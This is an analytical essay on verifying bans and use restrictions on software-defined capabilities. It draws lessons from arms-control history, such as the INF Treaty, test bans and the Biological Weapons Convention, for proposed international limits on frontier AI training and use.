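# Verifying Bans and Use Restrictions on Software-Defined Capabilities, from Chemical Weapons to Frontier AI

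## Bans, use restrictions and the task of checking them

Governments limit dangerous technologies with two kinds of rule. A prohibition, or ban, makes every instance of an object or activity a violation. A use restriction allows the object but forbids some uses of it. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two. It bans the weapons but allows many of the chemicals that could go into them to be used in industry, farming and medicine. Export controls rely more on use restrictions. Governments often allow the export of a supercomputer or an advanced chip on condition that the buyer use it only for certain kinds of work. Researchers and diplomats now propose both kinds of rule for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones today.

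Bans and use restrictions require inspectors to check different things. Suppose one school bans phones and another allows them only for schoolwork. A teacher at the first school who sees a phone has found a violation. A teacher at the second also has to find out what the phone is being used for, which means looking at the screen at the right moment and perhaps deciding whether a video about volcanoes counts as homework. Both school rules and treaties list permitted uses, such as medical research, that are expressly allowed. This leaves less room for argument, but someone still has to match what they see to an entry on the list. That is why people commonly think bans are easier to check, which is often true but not always.

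A ban can also cover an activity, which is harder to detect than a forbidden object because it can stop before an inspector arrives. The inspector must either catch it in progress or find traces it left behind. Most bans proposed for AI cover activities.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Verification is the gathering and judging of evidence on whether a party is keeping a rule. The gathering is called monitoring, and it is worth distinguishing from the judging because the two go wrong in different ways. For example, a worldwide network listens for nuclear test explosions. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts 21 of the network's facilities in Australia, including seismic stations, which record tremors in the ground. Recording a tremor is monitoring. Somebody must then judge whether the tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, and can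 err by accusing a country that tested nothing or by clearing one that tested a bomb. Enforcement is what other governments do about a violation, whether they protest, impose sanctions or let the matter drop.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The Board, a panel of scientists whose views are independent of the UN's own, expects verification to detect violations, deter them, and let parties show openly that they are complying. A government that keeps a rule has its own reason to want inspectors, because rivals who cannot check will assume it is breaking the rule. The Lowy Institute article treats this distrust as the main obstacle to any agreed slowdown in AI development, since a signatory who expects the others to cheat has an incentive to cheat as well.

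Inspection also carries risks for a party that follows the rules. An inspector who learns how a company trains its models has learned something a competitor would pay for, and a list of where a country keeps its computers is useful to an enemy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's definition therefore requires that the check not compromise the AI system's security or expose proprietary information. The choice of inspector also matters. A country with leading AI companies of its own could go easy on them or use an inspection to spy on their competitors, so the Lowy Institute article recommends Australia, which has no frontier models, as a contributor to a joint inspection body.

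In computing, checking and enforcing can happen in a single step, whereas nuclear inspectors have no comparable means of enforcement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company that rents out the computers then confirms that notice was given before it grants access. That company would gather and judge the evidence, and if the notice was missing, it would also enforce the rule by refusing access.

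### Capabilities that depend on software

A software-defined capability is something a machine can or cannot do because of its software or settings, not its physical build. In the European Union, for example, the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle must stop assisting the rider at 25 kilometers an hour. On many models that limit is a software setting, and an owner can lift it with an app or a small plug-in device without changing the frame, battery or motor. A police officer who inspects the bicycle by eye therefore learns almost nothing about how fast it will go. The officer has to test it or read out the software, and the owner may change the setting again afterward.

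AI raises this difficulty on a much larger scale, and explaining how requires four terms. The first is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. People measure it in operations (single arithmetic steps) or in chip-hours. The total number of operations is the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the number of seconds. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would complete 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, if they never sat idle. Five thousand such chips would need twenty-three days for the same work. An inspector who only counts chips therefore knows how fast a site could work but not how much computing it has done.

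Training is the computation that creates or changes an AI model. A program shows the model many examples and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each batch to improve its answers. Training includes later adjustments to a working model, which can take far less computation than the run that first produced it.

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions. A chatbot performs inference when it replies to a customer, as does an AI agent at each step of writing and testing software. The same chips in the same building can do training one day and inference the next, so software determines a data center's purpose much as it determines the bicycle's top speed.

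An AI model is made up of weights, the numbers that training produces, which are stored as a computer file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file leaves the original untouched, so nothing goes missing to reveal that a copy was made.

Because files are so easy to copy, proposals for checking AI usually start with the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for doing so. First, frontier AI requires compute, and by the Board's figure the amount used in training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, large computing sites are physical and hard to hide. Third, suppliers can withhold chips. Fourth, compute can be measured. Fifth, few companies control it, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. These are good reasons to think that an inspector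 could find the machines and estimate their power, but much weaker reasons to think the inspector could tell what the machines are doing. The Board warns that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to prove anything about them to an outsider.

### Three sample rules

Three rules cover most of the range between a plain ban and a plain use restriction. Call them A, B and C.

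- **Rule A:** no training run above a stated number of operations. An inspector would have to see enough of every large computing site, including any that a government has tried to hide, to total the operations that went into each run.
- **Rule B:** data centers may run approved models but may not train. An inspector would have to see that every job on the chips is inference, and that the model doing it is on the approved list.
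- **Rule C:** a capable model may be used for cyber defense but not attack. An inspector would have to see what the model did, to whose computer systems, and whether the owners of those systems had agreed to it.

Rule A bans an activity above a threshold. The Lowy Institute article gives a similar rule as an example of what an agreement might contain, a cap on the compute that signatories may spend on training new models. Since smaller runs stay lawful, a verifier has to establish how much compute a run used as well as whether it took place, and the rule has to define what counts as one run. A developer who stops just below the limit and later resumes from the saved weights has carried out either two lawful runs or one unlawful one, depending on the drafting. A run above the limit is a violation whatever its purpose, even if the developer meant to cure cancer.

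Rule B is a use restriction for the owner of the building, because the data center, the chips and most of the work are lawful, but it completely bans training inside the building. An inspector therefore has to tell training from inference and, which is harder, establish which model is running. The Lowy Institute article cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help to distinguish training from other computation. A power meter is little help in identifying the model. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, add-on devices that measure energy use or traffic between chips cannot attest to internal information about the computation. A meter might show that a hall full of chips is serving a model, but not whether the rule permits that model.

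Compliance with rule C depends on the purpose for which someone uses a model. A defender and an attacker may both ask the model to search the same program for the same flaws, the defender to repair them and the attacker to break in. The two requests may match word for word, and so may the computation that follows. They differ in who owns the program and what happens to the answer, and both of those facts lie outside the data center. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the use of AI in a particular industry, such as healthcare, finance or the military, among the things that somebody could verify. Rule C requires a finer distinction, since attack and defense take place in the same industry, sometimes at the same company and with the same staff. The Board's examples of what is feasible to verify now or soon include the amount of compute, its location and its split between training and inference,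 which are the facts needed to check rules A and B, but they do not include the purpose for which someone uses a model.

### The diplomatic position at the end of 2026

The question is timely because the two leading AI powers have begun to talk about limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. During the September visit, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue on risks and benefits and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that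 the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Both measures are useful, but neither lets one government check the other, because each hears only what its counterpart decides to tell it.

In Shenzhen, the two leaders used stronger language than before, but it still had little content. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but did not define it. On the same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In China's version, reported in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on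 both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That principle is hard to dispute, but it specifies no object, activity or forbidden use, so an inspector would not know what to look for.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific the day after the meeting, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a use restriction in the strict sense, because armed forces may use AI but may not let it launch a major operation alone. Checking it would be closer to checking rule C than rule A, since an inspector would need to see inside a military command system, establish that a person made the decision, and judge whether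 that person did more than press a button. Whether such a system waits for human approval may itself be a software setting. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding will work, and the Chinese report of the meeting does not mention military decisions.

Britain has a broader text in mind. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

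- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Unlike the Shenzhen statements, which assign the checking to nobody, the third guardrail assigns it to experts. It does not specify who would appoint them, what they could demand to see or what would happen if a developer refused. The fourth contains a use restriction as wide as rule C but no procedure for checking it. More detail may come soon, because Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the Miami meeting. The government has put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's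 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so there may be no British inspection system for other countries to copy. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

Whether workable procedures could follow is disputed. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found experts more divided. Their estimates for building checks into chips that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even if the more sophisticated versions can be built, they would take some years to spread through the world's computers, so the Board expects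 verification to start with simpler tools, such as tamper-resistant records and developers' self-reports. It adds that self-reports cannot replace outside checks.

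## Why a complete ban is often easier to check

Part of the case for bans comes from an argument about wartime restraint rather than inspection. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between adversaries, asked why the European armies of the Second World War did not use gas on one another. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reproduces the passage. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed gas, but in Schelling's view it only gave each side an agreement it could keep for as long as the other did. He gave more weight to the form of the rule. A rule allowing "some gas" leaves open how much, where and in what circumstances. Schelling granted that a rule allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning might have made sense. But armies at war can rarely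 negotiate the wording. Each has to guess which limit the other will respect, and "no gas" is the limit both are most likely to guess.

Schelling thought that nuclear weapons, too, had no obvious limit other than zero. A government that allows itself ten has no obvious reason to stop there rather than at eleven, and one that has bombed an airfield with a nuclear weapon will soon find a bridge that is almost as good a target.

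Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the present, and found that complete bans have usually done better than rules about particular uses. Bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, and chemical and biological weapons have largely held. Rules that let submarines and bombers attack some targets but not others broke down in war. The 1980 rules on how armies could use land mines also failed, and the 1980 rules on incendiary weapons had mixed success. Some bans have also failed. A church council banned the crossbow in 1139 to little effect, and the 1899 ban on gas-filled projectiles did not prevent gas warfare in 1914–18.

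Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that the comparison has a weakness, because most of the successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective. States have given up blinding lasers, for example, but kept nuclear weapons. The better record of bans must therefore be partly due to which weapons states were willing to ban.

### Keeping a rule and checking it

The wartime failures are weaker evidence about verification than they seem. Lamberth and Scharre's 2023 article *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* describes how the submarine and bombing rules collapsed. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany at first bombed only military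 targets. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler responded with the Blitz.

The submarine rule was very hard to keep but easy to check, since nobody needed an inspector to discover either violation. By contrast, a country with no interest in germ weapons finds a ban on them easy to keep but may have great trouble proving to its neighbors that it is complying. Lamberth and Scharre treat clarity, the ability to comply and the ability to verify as separate conditions for success, and their finding about simple bans concerns clarity. Two of the bans that armies mostly kept, the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on gas, had no formal verification. People who cite this history to show that bans are easier to check are relying on evidence that bans are easier to keep.

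Some of the simplicity is also only on the surface. Countries that join the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions promise never to use cluster munitions, which are bombs or shells that scatter smaller explosives. The definition then exempts any weapon that meets five conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten of the smaller explosives.
- Each of them weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target.
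- Each can destroy itself electronically.
- Each can also deactivate itself electronically.

Scharre and Lamberth report that Australia pressed for a definition of cluster munitions that would let it keep an artillery shell carrying two anti-tank munitions. The wording helps to stigmatize cluster munitions, but an inspector would still have to open the shells in a stockpile and apply the definition's five conditions.

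### An invented example of false alarms

A separate argument does concern inspection. Inspectors usually make more mistakes when judging what a thing is for than when checking whether it is there, and a hypothetical example shows how quickly these mistakes add up.

Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 sites, 10 of which are breaking the rule. Under a ban, they test for the forbidden object, and the test catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent sites. Under a use restriction, they must judge purpose from records, interviews and equipment, and this method catches 60 percent of violators and wrongly flags 10 percent of innocent sites.

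| | Presence test | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|
| Violators caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Innocent sites flagged | About 10 of 990 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of flagged sites that are violators | About 48% | About 6% |

The purpose test wrongly flags one in ten innocent sites. Because innocent sites outnumber violators by 99 to 1, most of the sites it flags are innocent. A government accused on the basis of this test could fairly reply that 99 of the test's 105 accusations were wrong. Repeating the test on the flagged sites would reduce the false alarms but miss more violators. If the second round made its errors independently, about 10 false alarms would remain, but fewer than 4 of the 10 violators would still be flagged.

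These numbers are based on the assumption that the presence test is better, which may be wrong. A ban gives violators a strong reason to hide the object, whereas under a use restriction it can sit openly on a declared site. If hiding cut the presence test's detection rate to 20 percent, the test would miss 8 of the 10 violators, while the purpose test would miss only 4. A ban requires inspectors to find the object instead of judging its purpose, so its advantage depends on how hard the object is to find.

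### The zero option for missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, is the best-known case of negotiators choosing a complete ban over a ceiling. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. In November 1981, Ronald Reagan offered to give up the new American missiles planned for Europe if Moscow dismantled its own. The Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 300 instead, according to Santa Clara University's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The talks at first covered only Europe, but NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* says negotiators later extended them to the whole world and to shorter-range missiles.

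A limit of zero helps inspectors because one confirmed missile is enough to show a violation. Under a ceiling of 300, a photograph of a missile in a forest proves only that the Soviet Union has at least one. The Americans would have to establish that the total had passed 300 while the missiles were moving around on trucks. A worldwide ban also removes the excuse that a missile belongs in Asia and is only passing through.

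A complete ban also outlaws the activities that support a missile force. A country allowed 300 missiles may build replacements and fire some in tests, and it could use both to conceal a larger force. The American draft treaty banned production, modernization and flight tests along with the missiles. In a statement held by the American Presidency Project, Reagan said the draft moved on from an earlier text that would only have reduced the missiles to a set level, and he promised verification "tailored to a double global zero outcome".

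Even so, the complete ban still required inspections. The treaty was the first in American history to put US inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Inspections were needed partly because a factory could make both banned and lawful missiles. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe the solution, a sensor at the factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The ban therefore required a test to tell similar missiles apart, but the test concerned a missile's type, not anybody's intentions.

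Lamberth and Scharre point to a broader version of this tactic. Cold War governments worried mainly about nuclear warheads, but several of their treaties limited whole classes of missile, whatever the missiles carried. Satellites can detect a missile but not the warhead inside it. A rule against only nuclear-armed missiles would have allowed some conventional ones, but someone would have had to check what each missile carried. This is the strongest evidence that a wider ban can be easier to check, although it also required governments to give up missiles that nobody was worried about.

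### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

Widening a ban works only if inspectors can recognize the wider category and countries can do without it. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a theory of when that is likely. It describes dual-use technology, meaning technology with both military and civilian uses, along two dimensions.

The first dimension is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian. Four attributes determine it:

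- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armor that no cargo ship carries. A culture of microbes for a weapon may look the same as one for a vaccine.
- **Development pathway.** If the civilian and military versions come from the same equipment and methods, a country can travel most of the way to the weapon while claiming to build the civilian product. Fuel for power reactors and material for bombs can come from the same plant.
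- **Doctrine and deployment.** Militaries may put the technology in distinctive places. By the 1970s, nuclear missiles stood in underground silos while space rockets took off from well-known launch centers.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn the civilian version into the military one, the more time others have to notice.

The second dimension is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Technologies that are cheap to produce and useful for many tasks spread widely. Integration matters because inspecting a widely used technology can reveal information beyond what the inspection is meant to check. An inspector at a drone factory may learn a good deal about other military drones and about commercial designs that a competitor would like to have, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the host country's tanks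 or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe applied these ideas to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed character over time and count as more than one case, so there are 29 cases in four groups.

| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | What Vaynman and Volpe report |
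|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range missiles after 1970 | Few obstacles to agreement |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by spying or by inspections with restricted access |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear technology | Some agreements, with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 | Almost no agreements |

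Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had been moved into silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

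Even a complete ban can be hard to check if it requires judging what a machine is for. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify this. Those talks failed, as did a later round, and in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections intrusive enough to help might expose American secrets.

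Allied inspectors in Germany faced the same difficulty after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the manufacture of war material, and the inspectors had instructions to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Germany had about 7,000 factories, and many could make both civilian and military goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, disguised its artillery production as railway work.

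The theory explains these cases well, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 29 cases implies. Only two fall in the most favorable group, and people who know how the negotiations ended had to use their judgment to code the cases. Vaynman and Volpe also tried to isolate the effect of technology, so they set aside the political reasons that agreements succeed or fail. They excluded semiconductors and high-performance computers because neither is itself a weapon, though they rated both as hard to distinguish and widely used, the least promising combination.

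### How much inspection a country can accept

A country may refuse inspections even when it intends to keep the rule. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains an advantage in a war or an arms race. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and model it with two countries, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it.

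Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, their condition for deterring secret cheating is:

[p + (1 − p) × d] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that monitors catch it if it has not yet succeeded. R is the largest reward the other country can offer for compliance, G is the cheater's gain from success compared with being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the program. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the reward ends if monitors catch the program or if it succeeds and becomes known. The right side is the expected gain.

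With invented values of 0.1 for p, 10 for R, 1 for c and 40 for G, the expected gain from cheating is 3, and monitors need at least a 22 percent chance of catching the program to deter it. If G doubles to 80, the expected gain rises to 7 and the required chance of detection rises to 67 percent. Suppose also that any monitoring with more than a 50 percent chance of detection would expose so much about the country's defenses that its rival would prefer to attack. An agreement is then possible when G is 40 but not when G is 80.

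This creates a problem for complete bans. Coe and Vaynman point out that holding a technically capable country to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to zero. A hidden bomb gives a country with no others much more than it gives a country with a hundred, so G is larger under the ban. Although a single sighting proves more under a ban, inspectors must also miss less. The INF Treaty mostly avoided this problem, presumably because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations from the planned inspections but judged the plan good enough.

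The Americans first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but dropped the idea after concluding that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms in their own most sensitive plants. The later plan gave inspectors access to only one missile production facility. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They did not agree on similar limits for armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly stocked its defenses were.

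A complete ban can go badly when the trade-off is severe, as it did in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was forbidden to have any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a single hidden one would have proved a violation. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 and had no such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003. But it had obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that guarded him, which had also been in charge of hiding the weapons programs. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and under the ban Iraq had no easy way to prove that it had none.

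How easy a ban is to check also depends on which activity it covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that explodes in a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production takes large, slow plants, and there are few of them. Building the weapon is a small job that could be done at many military bases and pass for tests of ordinary explosives. Both rules are complete bans, but the second would need far more intrusive inspections.

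### Bans without inspectors, and complicated rules that worked

A ban can be complete and still be hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapon but has no inspectorate. Microbes have peaceful uses, so the treaty allows them in types and quantities that those uses justify, which means that checking compliance still requires judging purpose. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) observes that the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley adds that talks on a verification system failed partly because of ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The ban on chemical weapons faces a similar problem of peaceful uses, but it does have inspectors.

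Nuclear power is the opposite case, a use restriction with a large inspectorate. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons may run reactors and even produce fissile material, provided they do not make bombs. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, describes the core task of the International Atomic Energy Agency as detecting in good time whether a country has diverted a significant quantity of material from civilian use. Inspectors can do much of this by measuring and accounting for the material, without guessing what a government intends.

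The missile treaties of the Cold War also show that a rule can be complicated and still be checkable. The two Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I and II) and the later New START treaty all allowed nuclear weapons and set detailed limits on them. Lamberth and Scharre treat these, along with the INF Treaty, as exceptions to their rule about simplicity. They say these treaties succeeded because only two countries had to agree and the limits applied in peacetime. A simpler reason is that the SALT limits covered objects that a satellite could count. The length of the treaty text was not the obstacle in either of two accounts of why SALT I succeeded after the failure of 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles had become easier to tell from space rockets.

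For nuclear testing, however, a partial ban was easier to check than a complete one. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating an end to all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would require on-site inspection. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. They also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive inspection.

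Daley concludes from the episode that scientists set neither number. Seismologists could establish how many tremors would remain unexplained, but governments had to decide how many to accept. Opponents of a ban could exploit the same uncertainty. For example, a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be, so opponents could assume the easiest conditions for cheating and reject any treaty that did not rule it out.

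Daley expects this to happen again if the United States and China negotiate over monitoring large AI training runs, and fears a vicious circle. A government worried about spying restricts the inspectors' access. The restrictions leave doubts, which domestic opponents use to demand stricter proof, and that requires more access. Better monitoring tools may not help, because a tool that finds more evidence of cheating in the same data may also reveal more secrets.

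As a remedy, Daley suggests testing the instruments jointly before governments commit to positions. There is a precedent in nuclear testing, where an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and trying out methods that later went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for a program of that length and proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

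## What changes when a capability depends on software

Most of the rules in the previous section limit things that take months or years to build. If inspectors count a country's missiles in March and return in September, any extra missiles must have left a factory in the meantime, and somebody may have noticed. Software gives no such warning. When nothing but software separates a permitted machine from a forbidden one, an inspection can fail in four steps:

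1. An inspector examines the machine, finds permitted software on it and records the fact.
2. The inspector leaves.
3. The owner installs different software, perhaps within minutes and on thousands of machines at once.
4. The machine looks the same as before, so nobody outside can tell that anything has changed.

The owner can then put the permitted software back before the next visit.

Lamberth and Scharre argue that a military AI weapon that chooses its own targets may look just like one that cannot, since inspectors may see a vehicle's cameras but not the program that uses them. A state could also pass an inspection and then update its weapons, far faster than it could build another missile or a uranium enrichment plant. They therefore consider inspection a weak way to check such weapons until somebody solves this problem. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study of how to check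 military AI systems, agrees that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term. The same applies outside the military, since a developer can alter an AI model after testing.

### How often inspectors would have to come

More frequent visits would help, and some simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose inspectors arrive without warning at random moments, r times a year on average, and always recognize a violation when they see one. A violation lasts d years. Divide that period into n short slices. The chance of a visit during any one slice is about rd/n, so the chance of no visit at all is about (1 − rd/n)^n. As the slices get shorter, this approaches e^(−rd), where e is about 2.718. The chance of catching the violation is therefore:

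1 − e^(−rd)

| Length of violation | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year | 52 visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 month | 28% | 63% | 99% |
| 3 days | 3% | 9% | 35% |

Four visits a year are enough to catch a violation that lasts twelve months, such as running a forbidden production line, but they would almost always miss one that lasts three days. Inspectors would need about 280 visits a year, close to a permanent presence, to have a 90 percent chance of catching a three-day violation.

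Repeated violations are riskier. An owner who runs forbidden software three days a month is in violation 36 days a year, and four random visits would have about a one-in-three chance of catching them. Mittelsteadt points out that not knowing whether they will be caught can itself discourage violators. But it will not discourage someone who needs the forbidden function only once, for instance on the first day of a war.

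All these figures assume that inspections are a surprise. Inspectors usually have to give notice, if only to get visas and an escort. If the notice is longer than the time it takes to restore the permitted software, the chance of catching the violation falls to nearly zero, however many visits there are. A base that has 24 hours' notice and needs one hour to reinstall the software will pass every time, unless it forgets to erase some record of the change. The same notice is much less useful for hiding a factory.

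### Conversion time

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator and former deputy secretary of defense, proposed a test for deciding whether verification is good enough. As Mittelsteadt quotes it, one side must be able to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. A rough version of the test is:

conversion time > detection time + response time

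Conversion time is the time needed to turn a permitted object or activity into a forbidden one. Detection time runs from the start of the conversion until other governments know about it. Response time is how long they then need to do something useful.

With four random visits a year, it takes about nine months to reach a 95 percent chance that at least one visit has taken place. If the other governments then need three months to respond, they are reasonably safe only if the conversion takes at least a year. Building a battleship took longer than that, but installing a program does not. Even with weekly random visits, it would take about three weeks to reach the same 95 percent chance, and any response would come after that.

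Nitze's wording is less strict than the formula in one respect, because a violation may bring no benefit until long after the conversion. A data center could switch from permitted work to forbidden training in minutes, but a large training run would need weeks or months to produce anything, and inspectors could use that time. The owner of a missile launcher, by contrast, can use it as soon as it is ready.

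A conversion often also involves physical work, such as fitting new equipment or delivering new missiles, and changing the software may then be the quickest part. The United States and Russia had a long dispute over whether converting missile launchers in Europe would take more than a software change.

### The launchers in Romania and Poland

The Mark 41, or Mk 41, is a set of vertical launch tubes on US Navy ships. It can fire interceptors, which destroy incoming missiles, and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which attack targets on land. In 2016 the United States opened Aegis Ashore, a missile defense site in Romania that uses a land-based version of the launcher, and it planned another in Poland. The INF Treaty still banned ground-launched missiles with the Tomahawk's range, along with their launchers. Russia said the sites broke the treaty because they could fire Tomahawks.

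The State Department replied in a December 2017 fact sheet, reproduced in DefenseMirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*, that the land-based launcher was not the same as the one on ships, though the two shared some structural parts. The department said the land-based launcher lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment to launch a Tomahawk, and that the basing agreements with Romania and Poland recorded the sites' defensive purpose.

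The United States had the better legal case. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained* that under the treaty a launcher became a violation only once it had launched a banned missile from the ground, which no Mk 41 had done. Russia still could not infer from this what the launchers could do. Some earlier arms agreements had required similar systems with different purposes to have visible differences related to their function, but the INF Treaty did not require this of the Mk 41.

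The INF Treaty ended on August 2, 2019, after the United States withdrew. It had accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Sixteen days later, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California, and hit a target more than 500 kilometers away (Dahlgren 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The Federation of American Scientists thought the test needed little preparation because it combined an existing missile with an existing launcher, which appeared to be bolted to a truck trailer.

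Vladimir Putin said that firing such missiles from Romania "only requires software tweaks", according to the Associated Press' *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response* (2019). A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Truthdig's *Putin Orders Russia to Respond After U.S. Missile Test*, said it would take "industrial-level construction", including major new equipment as well as software changes. Putin's description implies a conversion time of perhaps hours, and the Pentagon's implies perhaps months. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Did the Pentagon Conduct a Treaty-Violating Test?* said that the difference between the two configurations appeared to be in software, and that Russia could not know how long a change would take or whether it had already happened.

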